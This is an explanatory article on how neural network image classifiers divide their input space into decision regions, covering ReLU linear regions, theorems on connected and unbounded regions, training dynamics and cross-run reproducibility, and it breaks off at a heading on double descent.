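# How neural network classifiers divide the input space, and why the division generalises

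## Inputs as points, categories as regions

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It passes the numbers that make up the input through layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples whose labels they know, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels most or all of those examples correctly. The trained network usually does well on new examples too, which is the reason for building it.

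A neural network is trained on a limited number of examples, but it will then label any input of the right format. It therefore divides the set of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. The locations of these regions explain why a network can label photographs it wasn't trained on, and why a change too faint for a person to notice can make it fail. Researchers have studied these regions mostly on images, whose input space is the easiest to measure.

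### From an image to a point

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's course on computer vision, use a toy image of four pixels whose brightnesses, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Write the four numbers in a row and they become the coordinates of a single point in a four-dimensional space. "Dimension" means nothing more mysterious here than one number that can vary on its own. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the count climbs fast. Much of the research uses three datasets:

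| Dataset | Contents | Image format | Dimensions | Possible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | about 10^1,888 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | about 10^7,398 |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 10^362,500 |

The last column is 256 multiplied by itself once for each dimension, since each number can take 256 values.

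A classifier's input space is the set of all inputs it can receive. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) rescale every pixel value to run from 0 to 1. The input space then becomes a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, written [0,1]^D.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, a tiny fraction of the 10^7,398 possible images. Collecting more would still leave almost all of the space uncovered, since all of humanity has seen only about 10^20 images, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech. Something other than the training examples must therefore determine the labels of nearly all possible images.

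### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function h that assigns one label to every point of the input space. A neural network computes a score (or logit) for each class, then picks the class with the largest score. In the Stanford lecture's toy example, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. Other weights and constants give a cat score of −96.8 and a ship score between the two, so the label is "dog". A deep network does far more arithmetic to compute its scores, but it picks the label in the same way.

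Most networks also convert the scores into confidences, which are positive and add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_c(x) = exp(s_c(x)) / [exp(s_1(x)) + … + exp(s_K(x))]

Here s_c(x) is the score of class c for the input x, and K is the number of classes. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat picture that scores 3.2 for the right class and 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong ones. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the confidences are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the network gets this picture wrong with 87% confidence. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out that softmax leaves the largest score the largest, so it does not change the label. Confidence is a rescaled score, and the formula does not guarantee that a network with a confidence of 0.87 will be right 87% of the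 time.

The decision region of class c is the set of all inputs that receive the label c:

R_c = {x : s_c(x) > s_j(x) for every other class j}

Except when the top scores tie, every input falls in exactly one region, so the regions fill the input space without overlapping. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) gives the same definition in set notation. *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) mentions an alternative, in which a region holds only the inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an input with a top confidence of 0.3 belongs to no region, although it would belong to one if the highest score decided. Salvatore and colleagues use this threshold and call the set of inputs above it the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

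The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores are equal and the label changes. The margin of an input is the length of the smallest change that brings it to that boundary. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people still see the same thing, but the classifier changes its label. On CIFAR-10, the most common limit on the alteration is 8 steps out of 255 for each of an image's 3,072 numbers.

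If the input space is pictured as a flat surface, the network's confidence in "cat" can be plotted as a height above each point. The result is a prediction landscape, which slopes down from the inputs confidently classified as cats towards those of other classes. Each class has its own landscape, and class scores can be plotted instead of confidences. The landscapes contain more information than the regions because they also show how steeply confidence falls towards a boundary.

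### Error on old and new examples

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the basic quantities of learning theory with an example about mangoes. A buyer at a market wants to predict whether a mango is good from two numbers, its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). The input space is then a square. Any classifier picks out part of the square as the good mangoes, and a very simple one separates that part from the rest with a straight line.

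The mangoes that the buyer has already tasted form the training set S. The empirical error of a classifier h is the share of them that it gets wrong:

L_S(h) = (number of examples (x, y) in S with h(x) ≠ y) / (number of examples in S)

where x stands for a mango's two numbers and y for its true label. The buyer, of course, cares about the next mango. Learning theory assumes that old and new examples come independently from one source, a probability distribution D over inputs and labels, and defines the true risk as the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw from it:

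L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D

The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between a classifier's true risk and its empirical risk, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|. In the ordinary sense, a classifier generalises well when its true risk is low. A small gap does not guarantee this, since a classifier that is wrong on half of the training examples and half of new ones has a gap of zero.

A low empirical error is not always evidence of a low true risk. Li and colleagues describe the nearest neighbour classifier, which stores all its training images and gives a new image the label of the closest stored one. It scores perfectly on its training set, however badly it does on other images, because every training image is its own nearest neighbour. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of labelled examples, which they use only to estimate the true risk.

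The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and not on the size of the population, as Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan explain in *Foundations of Data Science*. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are therefore enough to estimate a network's true risk, even though there are 10^7,398 possible images. If the true risk is 5%, the network's error on 10,000 fresh test images will nearly always be within about half a percentage point of that. The estimate applies only to inputs from the same source as the test images, because true risk weights each part of the input space by how often the source produces inputs there. A network can therefore have a true risk close to zero while its labels are meaningless across almost the entire volume of the space.

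### The categories people have in mind

The true category region for "cat" is the set of inputs that people would agree to call cats. It is the natural standard for judging a learned region, but it is less reliable than it sounds.

People disagree about images near the edge of a category. One viewer may call a blurred animal 32 pixels wide a cat and another may call it a dog, and the pixels don't contain enough information to show who is right. Standard datasets mostly exclude such images. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reports that CIFAR-10 includes an image only if it contains one dominant object that is easy to identify as a member of its class. The images therefore come from the undisputed part of each category, but a network trained on them must still place its boundary somewhere in the disputed part.

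A larger difficulty is that most of the input space belongs to no category. An image made of 3,072 random numbers is almost always coloured static. Natural images lie in a thin, curved part of the space called the data manifold. They vary there in far fewer independent ways than the space allows, and the number of these ways is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimate it at about 20 for the images in a CIFAR-10 class. People would not call static a cat or a truck, but an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", so it must put static in some class, sometimes with high confidence. Its decision regions therefore fill the whole space, while the true category regions take up a tiny fraction of it. The two could match on and near the data manifold, but not across the whole space.

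### The popular picture

Introductions to the subject often illustrate these ideas with a drawing, and two from 2019 use the phrase "prediction landscape" in different senses. In *Strengthening Deep Neural Networks*, a practical book on inputs that fool networks, Warr (2019) uses it for a surface whose height is the network's confidence, with one landscape per class. *This is not a hot dog*, a blog post by the security company NVISO, uses it for the learned region itself. Warr's chapter *The Principles of Adversarial Input* aims to build intuition by "analogy and approximation" before any detailed mathematics.

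In the blog post's drawing, the simpler of the two, a black square stands for all images of a given size. A blue patch inside it holds every image of a hot dog, and an orange patch, which covers most of the blue one, holds every image that the network labels "hot dog". The 500 training images lie inside both patches. The drawing supports three claims: images of hot dogs lie close together in the input space; new ones will therefore mostly fall inside the learned region (orange); and errors occur where the learned region differs from the true one (blue). On this account, an attacker only has to change an image slightly, so that it leaves the orange patch but stays in the blue one.

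Whether images of one class lie close together depends on how distance is measured. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. Moving the camera changes every pixel in a photograph of a cat, but the photograph still shows a cat. Distance in the input space is therefore a loose guide to similarity, and only measurement can show how the images of a class are arranged.

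The drawing does not explain why a network can generalise, although NVISO calls this "immediately obvious" from it. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that any number of classifiers fit the same training data perfectly but behave differently on all other inputs. For example, a region containing only the 500 training images would fit them all but reject every new hot dog. If trained networks do not form such regions, something about the network, the training procedure or the images must account for it.

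Errors occur where the learned region differs from the true one almost by definition, because an error is an input that the classifier labels differently from how people would. The drawing also shows the mismatch as a narrow strip along the edge of an otherwise correct region, which could easily be false.

### Distance and volume in many dimensions

Intuitions from two-dimensional drawings can be badly wrong in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A point on square grid paper has four immediate neighbours, while a CIFAR-10 image has up to 6,144, because each of its numbers can go one step up or down. A flat drawing cannot keep all of these next to the original, so it has to separate images that are almost identical.

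When there are enough dimensions, the distances between random points are also essentially equal. Two random points in the cube [0,1]^D have an expected squared distance of D/6, which for CIFAR-10 is 512, or a distance of about 22.6, and hardly any pair differs from that by more than a few per cent. Blum and colleagues derive the same effect for points whose coordinates follow a bell curve. On a flat square with sides of length 1, however, two random points may nearly touch or may lie at opposite corners. Small changes to many coordinates also add up to a large distance. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range, moves the image by 1.74, which is more than the diagonal of the square.

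Shrinking any shape by a fraction ε in every direction leaves (1 − ε)^d of its volume, where d is the number of dimensions. With ε at 1%, a patch on paper keeps 98% of its area, while a shape in 3,072 dimensions keeps about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball therefore lies in a thin layer just under its surface, and a high-dimensional region may lack the large interior of the orange patch, where a point looks far from any edge. Natural images are not random points, so this arithmetic doesn't determine how far a given photograph lies from a boundary, but it does mean that the drawing is no evidence of that distance.

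### Text as a discrete space

Text is discrete, so the picture of inputs as points in a continuous space has to change. A classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "good" and "bad", and a word cannot be changed by a small amount such as 3%. Pixel values also come in steps, but with 256 levels the steps are small enough to ignore for most purposes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens, so training examples cannot cover this input space either.

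The definitions of classifier, decision region and error apply to text unchanged. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* builds the input space by combining separate domains, one for each feature of the input, and a domain can be a list of words as well as a range of numbers. Boundary and margin need substitutes, because a discrete space has no surface between two regions, only pairs of neighbouring texts with different labels. The obvious substitute for the margin is the smallest number of token replacements that changes the label, but this number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Inside the network each token becomes a list of numbers, so distances and surfaces exist there, but most points in that inner space do not correspond to any text.

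## How a network divides the input space

### One cut and many cuts

A neural network is built from units, or neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, w·x + b. The points where the result is zero form a flat cut through the input space, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a flat surface of 3,071 dimensions for CIFAR-10 images. The result is positive on one side of the cut and negative on the other, so a two-class classifier with a single unit can only split the input space into two halves.

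Most units apply a further function to the result before passing it on. The most common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), relu(u) = max(0, u), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The unit is therefore "on" to one side of its cut and "off" to the other. This switching makes extra layers useful. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* points out that without it, a network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has.

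A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs. Each unit makes its own cut, and together the cuts divide the space into cells, one for each pattern of on and off that occurs. Three units with two inputs draw three lines across a plane. Three lines make at most seven cells, although three switches have eight settings. In general, n cuts in d dimensions make at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

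cells, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n cuts. With at least as many dimensions as cuts, the sum equals 2^n and every setting can occur. A layer of 100 units can therefore divide the space of CIFAR-10 images into 2^100 cells, or about 10^30.

### Later cuts bend

The second layer works on the outputs of the first. Its cuts are flat in the space of those outputs, but they usually have corners in the input space. Suppose the first layer computes relu(x1) and relu(x2), and a unit in the second layer switches on when their sum exceeds 1. Where both inputs are positive, the unit's cut is the sloping line x1 + x2 = 1. Where x1 is negative, the first layer replaces it with zero, so the cut is the horizontal line x2 = 1. Where x2 is negative, the cut is the vertical line x1 = 1. The whole cut runs in from the left, turns at (0, 1) and again at (1, 0), then runs downwards. No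 layer after the first can divide the quarter of the plane where both inputs are negative, because the first layer outputs two zeros for every point there.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) state in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, in general, a later unit's cut is flat inside each cell of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier unit's cut. They also prove that every cell is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Most papers call the cells linear regions. Strictly, a linear region can consist of several cells that share a formula, but the number of cells is usually close to the number of linear regions.

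Inside one cell, each unit is either on everywhere or off everywhere. A unit that is on passes on a weighted sum, and a unit that is off passes on zero. Each class score is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

s_c(x) = T_c·x + t_c

The weights T_c and the constant t_c differ from cell to cell, but the scores meet without a jump where two cells touch. Within a cell, classes i and j have equal scores where

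(T_i − T_j)·x + (t_i − t_j) = 0

which is the equation of a flat surface. The decision boundary of a ReLU network therefore consists of flat pieces that join at the borders between cells, and each decision region is a collection of flat-sided blocks. Most borders between cells are not decision boundaries, since the same class can have the highest score in many neighbouring cells. The description is exact only for ReLU and similar functions made of straight pieces. With a smooth function such as the sigmoid, which was once standard, the scores curve and there are no exact cells.

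### A worked example: XOR

In the XOR problem, a classifier must give the label 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to class 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to class 0. No single straight line can separate the two classes. To do so, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b would have to be positive at both points of class 1 and zero or negative at both points of class 0. Adding the values at the class 1 points gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, but adding the values at the class 0 points gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, and these cannot both be true. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* made this limitation famous in 1969, and interest in neural networks then collapsed for years.

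Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem. Let s = x1 + x2, let the score be

f = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1)

and let the label be 1 if f exceeds 0.5. The first unit switches on at the line s = 0 and the second at the line s = 1. These lines are parallel, so they make three cells instead of four:

| Cell | First unit | Second unit | Score f | Label 1 where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s < 0 | off | off | 0 | nowhere |
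| 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 | on | off | s | s > 0.5 |
| s > 1 | on | on | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s | s < 1.5 |

Class 1 is therefore the diagonal strip where s lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie in the middle of the strip, where s = 1 and f = 1. Class 0 is everything else. The strip separates it into two pieces, one containing (0, 0) and the other containing (1, 1), and f = 0 at both points.

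### When regions must be connected

A region is connected if a continuous path can join any two of its points without leaving it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region of a network is connected under three conditions:

- No hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the class scores) has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than there are inputs.
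- The weight matrix of each hidden layer has full rank, so no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the weights of other units in its layer.
- The function that each unit applies is continuous, always increases and can output any number. ReLU fails this condition. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero, meets it.

For a network with one hidden layer, the function need not be able to output every number, so the sigmoid also qualifies.

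The proof works backwards from the class scores to the input. The possible outputs of the last hidden layer that give class j the highest score are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected (in one piece). Under the three conditions, the inputs that a layer maps into a connected set also form a connected set. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the region of the input space assigned to class j is connected.

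The XOR network is narrow enough, with two inputs and two hidden units, but it breaks the other two conditions. Both hidden units have the weights (1, 1), so the weight matrix has rank one and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, s. ReLU is not one-to-one, because it maps every negative number to zero. Breaking either condition can be enough to split a class into separate pieces. If leaky ReLU with the constant 0.1, which is one-to-one, replaces ReLU in the example, class 1 consists of the strip 0.375 < s < 1.5 and a second piece where s < −3. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and full-rank weight matrices, in which one class has two pieces.

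The exception disappears if the second unit of the XOR network has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1 for x2. The matrix then has full rank, and the network still labels all four points correctly. The edges of the strip are no longer parallel and meet at (−49.5, 50). The two pieces of class 0 join beyond that tip, so the region is connected. But inside the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the pieces are as separate as before. Images also occupy a limited cube, so a theorem about the unlimited space is little help in determining whether a region is in one piece among actual images.

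Nguyen and colleagues argue that training almost always produces full-rank matrices, because matrices without full rank are vanishingly rare and training is noisy. They also show that the limit on width is tight. A leaky ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden units learned a disconnected region, which is impossible with two hidden units.

In another experiment, the researchers rotated a picture of a handwritten 1. Images turned by at most 5 degrees formed one class, and images turned by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the other. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units until it made no errors on the training images. By the theorem, its region for tilted digits had to be connected, so some path within it had to join the left-leaning digits to the right-leaning ones. The researchers found such a path through a slightly altered upright image. The network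 labelled every image they sampled along it as tilted, with high confidence, although many looked upright. They conclude that too narrow a network can be easier to fool, and they recommend at least one layer with more units than there are inputs.

### When regions must be unbounded

Narrow networks also cannot close off a region on all sides. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs, every connected piece of every decision region extends to infinity. Their theorem covers ReLU and any continuous activation function that always increases or always decreases, and it does not require the weight matrices to have full rank. In the XOR network, for example, the strip and both pieces of class 0 extend to infinity. The underlying geometry is that two lines cannot enclose a point in a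 plane, but three can form a triangle around it.

A narrow network therefore cannot separate a ball from a shell that surrounds it. Beise and colleagues tested this with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They trained networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers, 100 times each. None reached 100% test accuracy when the width equalled the number of inputs. With one more unit per layer, some did, although some designs with 8 or 20 inputs still failed in all 100 runs.

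In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) gave a new proof for ReLU networks that have at least two inputs and classify by comparing a single score with a threshold. They also showed that if a network has n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 units, then for almost all choices of weights and threshold, a decision region has at most one bounded piece. A class that consists of two separate bounded pieces therefore needs a wider layer or more layers.

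These limits seem to matter little for image classifiers. Beise and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the training images of MNIST with layers much narrower than the 784 inputs, and found the same for two similar datasets. They suggest that the relevant number may be the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is far lower than the number of inputs. Many image classifiers are also too wide for the theorems to apply. Convolutional networks apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. A layer that applies 64 filters at each position of a 224 × 224 image has about 3.2 million outputs, compared with 150,528 inputs. Whether such a network's regions are connected therefore has to be measured, as a later section describes.

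### Possible and actual numbers of cells

Depth can multiply the number of cells. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* gives an example with one input between 0 and 1 and four units in each layer. The outputs of the first layer combine into a zigzag with four straight pieces, each rising or falling across the full range from 0 to 1. The second layer applies the same zigzag to the result, so each piece becomes four, and L layers produce 4^L pieces. Ten layers, with 40 units in total, produce more than a million pieces, while a single layer of 40 units can produce at most 41 with one input.

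Such constructions need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of a similar network, whose output is a sawtooth, and most of the teeth disappeared. This is because a unit creates many cells along a line only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times there, which takes either very steep or very well coordinated changes. With ordinary random weights, each unit adds about one cut. They proved that the average number of cells along a line then grows in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth.

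The count also stayed low during training. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), reaching test accuracies of 95 to 98%. The number of cells along lines through a training image stayed close to the number of units throughout.

The gap between the possible and actual number of cells is larger on a plane. For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, formulas collected in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* put the maximum number of cells between 35 million and 148 million. For random weights, Hanin and Rolnick predicted half the square of the number of units, 96²/2 = 4,608, and found about that many. They then trained such networks for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra cells should help, and the number of cells rose by only a small factor.

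They conclude from such results that a deep network's division of the input space is not much more complex than that of a shallow network with the same number of units. This holds for the lines and planes they measured, but it is less clear for the whole input space. For an MNIST network with 192 hidden units, their theorem gives an upper bound of 2^192 on the average number of cells per unit of volume. This bound rules nothing out, because 192 units that are each on or off have only 2^192 possible settings. The theorem also assumes that the units' sums do not change too steeply and that their constants are not too concentrated. Training could violate either assumption, so the evidence for trained networks comes from the experiments.

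### Exact maps of a slice

Computing the label at many sample points gives an approximate map of a network's regions, but it can miss small cells. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, describe a program that computes the cells and the decision boundary exactly, up to rounding errors, on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. A typical slice is part of the plane through three chosen images. The program works through the layers in order:

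1. On the slice, the cut of each first-layer unit is a straight line. The program calculates where these lines cross each other and where they meet the edge of the slice.
2. It connects neighbouring crossing points along each line, which produces a mesh, and then searches for the smallest closed loops. Each loop is the outline of a cell. The search uses an inner edge twice, because it borders two cells, and an outer edge once.
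3. For each cell it works out the formula for the first layer's outputs. With this formula, the cuts of the second layer become straight lines on that cell, and the program divides the cell in the same way. It repeats the process for every further layer.
4. In each of the final cells, it finds the line where the two highest class scores are equal. Together these lines form the decision boundary on the slice.

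Hanin and Rolnick had already used a similar layer-by-layer method to count cells in small networks. SplineCam also handles large convolutional networks, but slowly. It took about seven minutes to compute 1,000 cells for a network with 138 million weights. It works only for piecewise linear networks.

Humayun and colleagues used it to compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. On the same slice for MNIST, the fully connected network had 318 cells and the convolutional network had 8,814, although it had slightly fewer weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image, so each filter makes many cuts. For a convolutional network that distinguished two kinds of cat, three larger slices contained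 60,455 to 119,895 cells. These counts depend on the size and position of the slice, so they cannot be compared directly with totals for an entire plane.

The program can also produce images that lie exactly on the decision boundary. In Fashion-MNIST, the images on the boundary between "top" and "trouser" had features of both garments, as they should if the boundary is well placed. In MNIST, some of the images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, so that part of the boundary was in the wrong place.

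A slice shows only two of the input space's hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Parts of a region that are connected on the slice are also connected in the full space, but parts that look separate on the slice may be connected outside it.

### How the cells change during training

Training moves the cuts and changes the formula in each cell. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the number of cells along a line fell slightly at first and then recovered. They speculate that a network first fits simple patterns, with larger cells, and later individual examples, with smaller ones. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) found similarly stable counts along lines over 100 epochs, for networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 units.

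The number of cells in an area can change more during training. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) tracked a network with three layers of 16 units as it learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Within a fixed square, the network had 206 cells before training, 198 after two epochs, 319 after five and 467 after 100. The final count was more than double the first, but far below the upper limit of about 2.6 million for a network of this shape. It is not settled whether harder tasks lead to more cells. *Expressivity Saturation* reports that networks use fewer cells as tasks become more complex, whereas Humayun and colleagues found a much finer division when they trained the same network to reproduce a more intricate outline.

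How the cells change during training also depends on where they are in the input space. When Humayun and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, the cells around training and test images shrank, while those far from natural images remained larger. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites later experiments by Humayun's group in which the number of cells near the data dropped sharply in the final phase of training, while the networks became harder to fool with small changes to the input. The two findings are compatible if cells first multiply near the data and then merge or move away. The same paper distinguishes "lazy" training, in which the cells hardly change, from more active training, in which they move considerably. According to *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), earlier work left open how and when the on-off patterns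 settle.

The decision boundary can move unevenly during training. Humayun and colleagues tracked it on two slices of the input space while a convolutional network learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. The boundary hardly changed between epochs 50 and 100, shifted suddenly between epochs 100 and 150, and stayed almost still from epoch 200 to epoch 300. The sudden shift moved it entirely outside one of the slices.

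## How training on a finite sample places the boundaries

### How one label affects other inputs

The CIFAR-10 training set provides labels for 50,000 images, but training on them also changes the scores of every other input, because the network uses the same weights for all inputs. A training step on one photograph of a cat may raise the cat score of some images a lot and leave that of others almost unchanged. The position of the boundaries depends on which inputs' scores change together.

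The standard training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes one example or a small batch at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the label badly. For a two-class network with a single score f, a step on the example x changes the weights from θ to

θ − η · (∂ℓ/∂f at x) · ∇θ f(x)

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derive what this does to the score at another input x′:

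change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (∂ℓ/∂f at x) · ⟨∇θ f(x′), ∇θ f(x)⟩

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ is the list of all the network's weights.
- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
- ∂ℓ/∂f is the slope of the loss ℓ with respect to the score at x. It is negative if a higher score would reduce the loss.
- ∇θ f(x) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the score at x rises when that weight increases.
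- ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results.

The approximation is accurate when the step is small. Only the inner product depends on x′, so it determines how the effect of the step varies across the input space. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) describes the two main cases. If the inner product is large and positive, the score at x′ moves in the same direction as the score at x, and if it is close to zero, the score at x′ hardly changes. With several classes, the inner product becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of classes, but the principle is the same.

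A small network shows the formula at work. It has two inputs and three hidden ReLU units, which compute relu(x1), relu(x2 − 0.5) and relu(−x1 + 2x2 + 1), and its score is the sum of the three results. Suppose training adjusts only the weights and constants of the hidden units. The gradient for a unit that is on is then the input itself, followed by a 1 for the constant, and the gradient for a unit that is off is zero. The inner product therefore equals (x·x′ + 1) times the number of units that are on at both inputs. For a training step at (1, 2), with a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss slope of −1, the scores change as follows:

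| Input x′ | x·x′ + 1 | Units on at both | Inner product | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training example | 6 | 3 | 18 | +0.18 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 15 | +0.15 |
| (4, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 | +0.05 |

If the units could not switch off, the score at (4, 0) would rise by 0.15, the same as at (2, 1), although (4, 0) is more than twice as far from the training example. He and Su find the same contrast between linear and ReLU networks in general. Two inputs in the same cell share all their active units, while distant inputs usually share fewer, so switching makes a label's effect more local.

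On two artificial datasets, He and Su compared the distance between two points with the relative change in their scores. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear ones. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) gives an example in which a training step on a picture of a cat changes the prediction for a tiger much more than for a turtle.

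He and Su also tested whether the similarities match human categories. They gave 1,000 images of two digits the same label, trained a network to tell them from other digits, and grouped the images whose scores moved together. For 5 and 9, a convolutional network recovered the two digits with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for a standard grouping by pixel values and 50% for chance. Its accuracy on five other pairs ranged from 64.1% to 91.3%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best result was 63.0%, so the evidence for photographs is much weaker. The method worked better with trained weights than with random ones, which suggests that a network partly learns which inputs to treat as similar.

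### A false label among correct ones

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" in the training set. Training steps on this image raise its "dog" score, while steps on similar, correctly labelled cats raise its "cat" score. At first the network fits almost no example well, so every step is large, and the many similar cats together move the prediction towards "cat". Once the network classifies those cats confidently, their loss gradients shrink towards zero and they have little further effect. Steps on the mislabelled image then turn its prediction towards "dog". *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) analyses this reversal and calls it a zig-zag path.

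The path was clearly visible in a small network trained on artificial data. In a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network with 18 layers) trained on CIFAR-10, the predictions for difficult images fluctuated too much to show it directly, but a moving average made the pattern clearer. The account also explains why stopping training early can help when some labels are wrong.

Similar training examples can influence each other's predictions enough to correct errors in their labels. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learned to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs, although the maps in its training set were badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realignment, the median error had fallen from 18 pixels to 3.5. If the same input appears n times with independent errors in its labels, the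 best single prediction is the average label, whose typical error is smaller by a factor of √n. Similar inputs reduce the error in the same way, but by less. This effect disappears once the network fits each label separately, as a large classifier usually does if it trains for long enough.

### Regions on planes between images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped the decision regions of trained networks on planes that each pass through three CIFAR-10 images. Subtracting the first image from each of the other two gives two directions, and moving from the first image along these directions reaches every point on the plane. Points inside the triangle formed by the three images are blends of them. The researchers computed the network's label at many points in and slightly beyond this triangle. This method is less exact than SplineCam,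 but it works for any network. They chose planes through real images because the regions far from natural images have little structure, as a later section explains.

To measure whether two networks draw the same regions, they defined a reproducibility score:

R = average over planes of (number of points where both networks give the same label) / (number of points)

They used 500 planes with 2,500 points each, which makes 1.25 million points for each pair of networks. The table gives the agreement between networks of the same design that started from different random weights and trained with SGD:

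| Network | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.74% | 95.30% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch's representation should depend on the others. MLP-Mixer also uses patches but combines them with fully connected layers. The vision transformer here was small, with six layers, which partly explains its low accuracy.

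The design of the network visibly affected the regions. Convolutional networks produced similar regions, whether or not they had skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer. The regions of the vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. On one plane, for example, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer had an "automobile" region in every run, while the convolutional networks had none. The fully connected network's regions were the most fragmented. The widest convolutional network had the highest agreement between runs, so the researchers studied width separately.

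### Double descent

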